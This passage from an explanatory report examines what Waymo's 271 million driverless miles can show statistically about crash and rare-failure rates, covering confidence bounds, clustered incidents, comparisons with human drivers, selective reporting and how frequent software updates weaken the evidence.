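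If crashes are independent, a count of 185 is consistent with a long-run average of between 159 and 214 over the same distance, with 95 per cent confidence. The reduction is then between 79 and 84 per cent, taking the human figure as exact. For rarer events, the formula for failure-free testing and its version for one failure give much weaker limits:

| Event | Times observed in 271 million miles | What the record supports at 95% confidence |
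|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | About 185 | Between 0.59 and 0.79 per million miles |
| A particular rare failure | 1 | No more than one per 57 million miles |
| A particular very rare failure | 0 | No more than one per 90 million miles |

A fault that causes a failure once in a billion miles would have about a 76 per cent chance of not appearing in Waymo's driving record. At an assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour, the cars have driven about 10.8 million hours. Even with no failures, Waymo would need about 28 times as much driving to support the target of one failure in 100 million driving hours.

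Failures in a fleet running the same software are probably not independent. Of the 24 closed-lane incidents that Waymo counted in April, May and the autumn, 15 happened on three days, presumably because several cars met the same closure and made the same mistake. Crashes are probably less clustered. Even if they came in groups of five, the estimated reduction would still be between about 76 and 88 per cent, so the evidence about common types of crash is strong.

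The comparison with human drivers is harder to check because it depends on matching the roads and the kinds of crash. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also favours Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The two studies differ too much for their percentages to be interchangeable, but both find a large reduction.

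Neither result provides much evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and paused them the following May, so most of its miles were probably on other roads. The closed-lane entries and the behaviour behind the 2025 school-bus recall caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would have been the same without these faults.

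### What field evidence leaves out

Failures inside a network may be more common than the published cases suggest, because companies and investigators rarely publish an analysis of the network itself. The cause field is blank in Waymo's recall reports on school buses and on the first freeway fault, although other fields explain some of the behaviour. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the school bus incidents in Austin. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days in total, but it estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

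Reporting is also selective. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency's original investigation. A driver's video drew attention to a Waymo car trying to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. If nobody films the same mistake, it may appear only in the company's logs. Waymo found its first known school-bus incident through its own monitoring, and police had not issued a ticket for it.

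Calculating a failure rate requires a count of successes as well as a complete list of failures. The first freeway recall report describes 13 entries into construction zones but doesn't give the number of zones Waymo's cars avoided. The failure rate would be 1.3 per cent if the cars had met 1,000 closures, but 0.013 per cent if they had met 100,000. An engineer needs the rate to judge whether the June update helped, since 11 later incidents could reflect either a poor fix or much more driving near closures.

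The software also changes as the miles accumulate. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for only about two months. If Waymo had split its 271 million miles equally among ten releases, each would have driven about 27 million miles. For a release with no failures of a particular kind, the upper limit on the rate of that failure would be one per nine million miles, ten times higher than the limit from the whole record.

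Most updates leave much of the driving unchanged, so discarding all earlier miles after each one would be too strict. But the school-bus fault arose when a change to one component altered how the car used another. Engineers can reuse an older driving record for behaviour they can show the update could not have affected. This is often possible for a corrected map but much harder for a retrained network.
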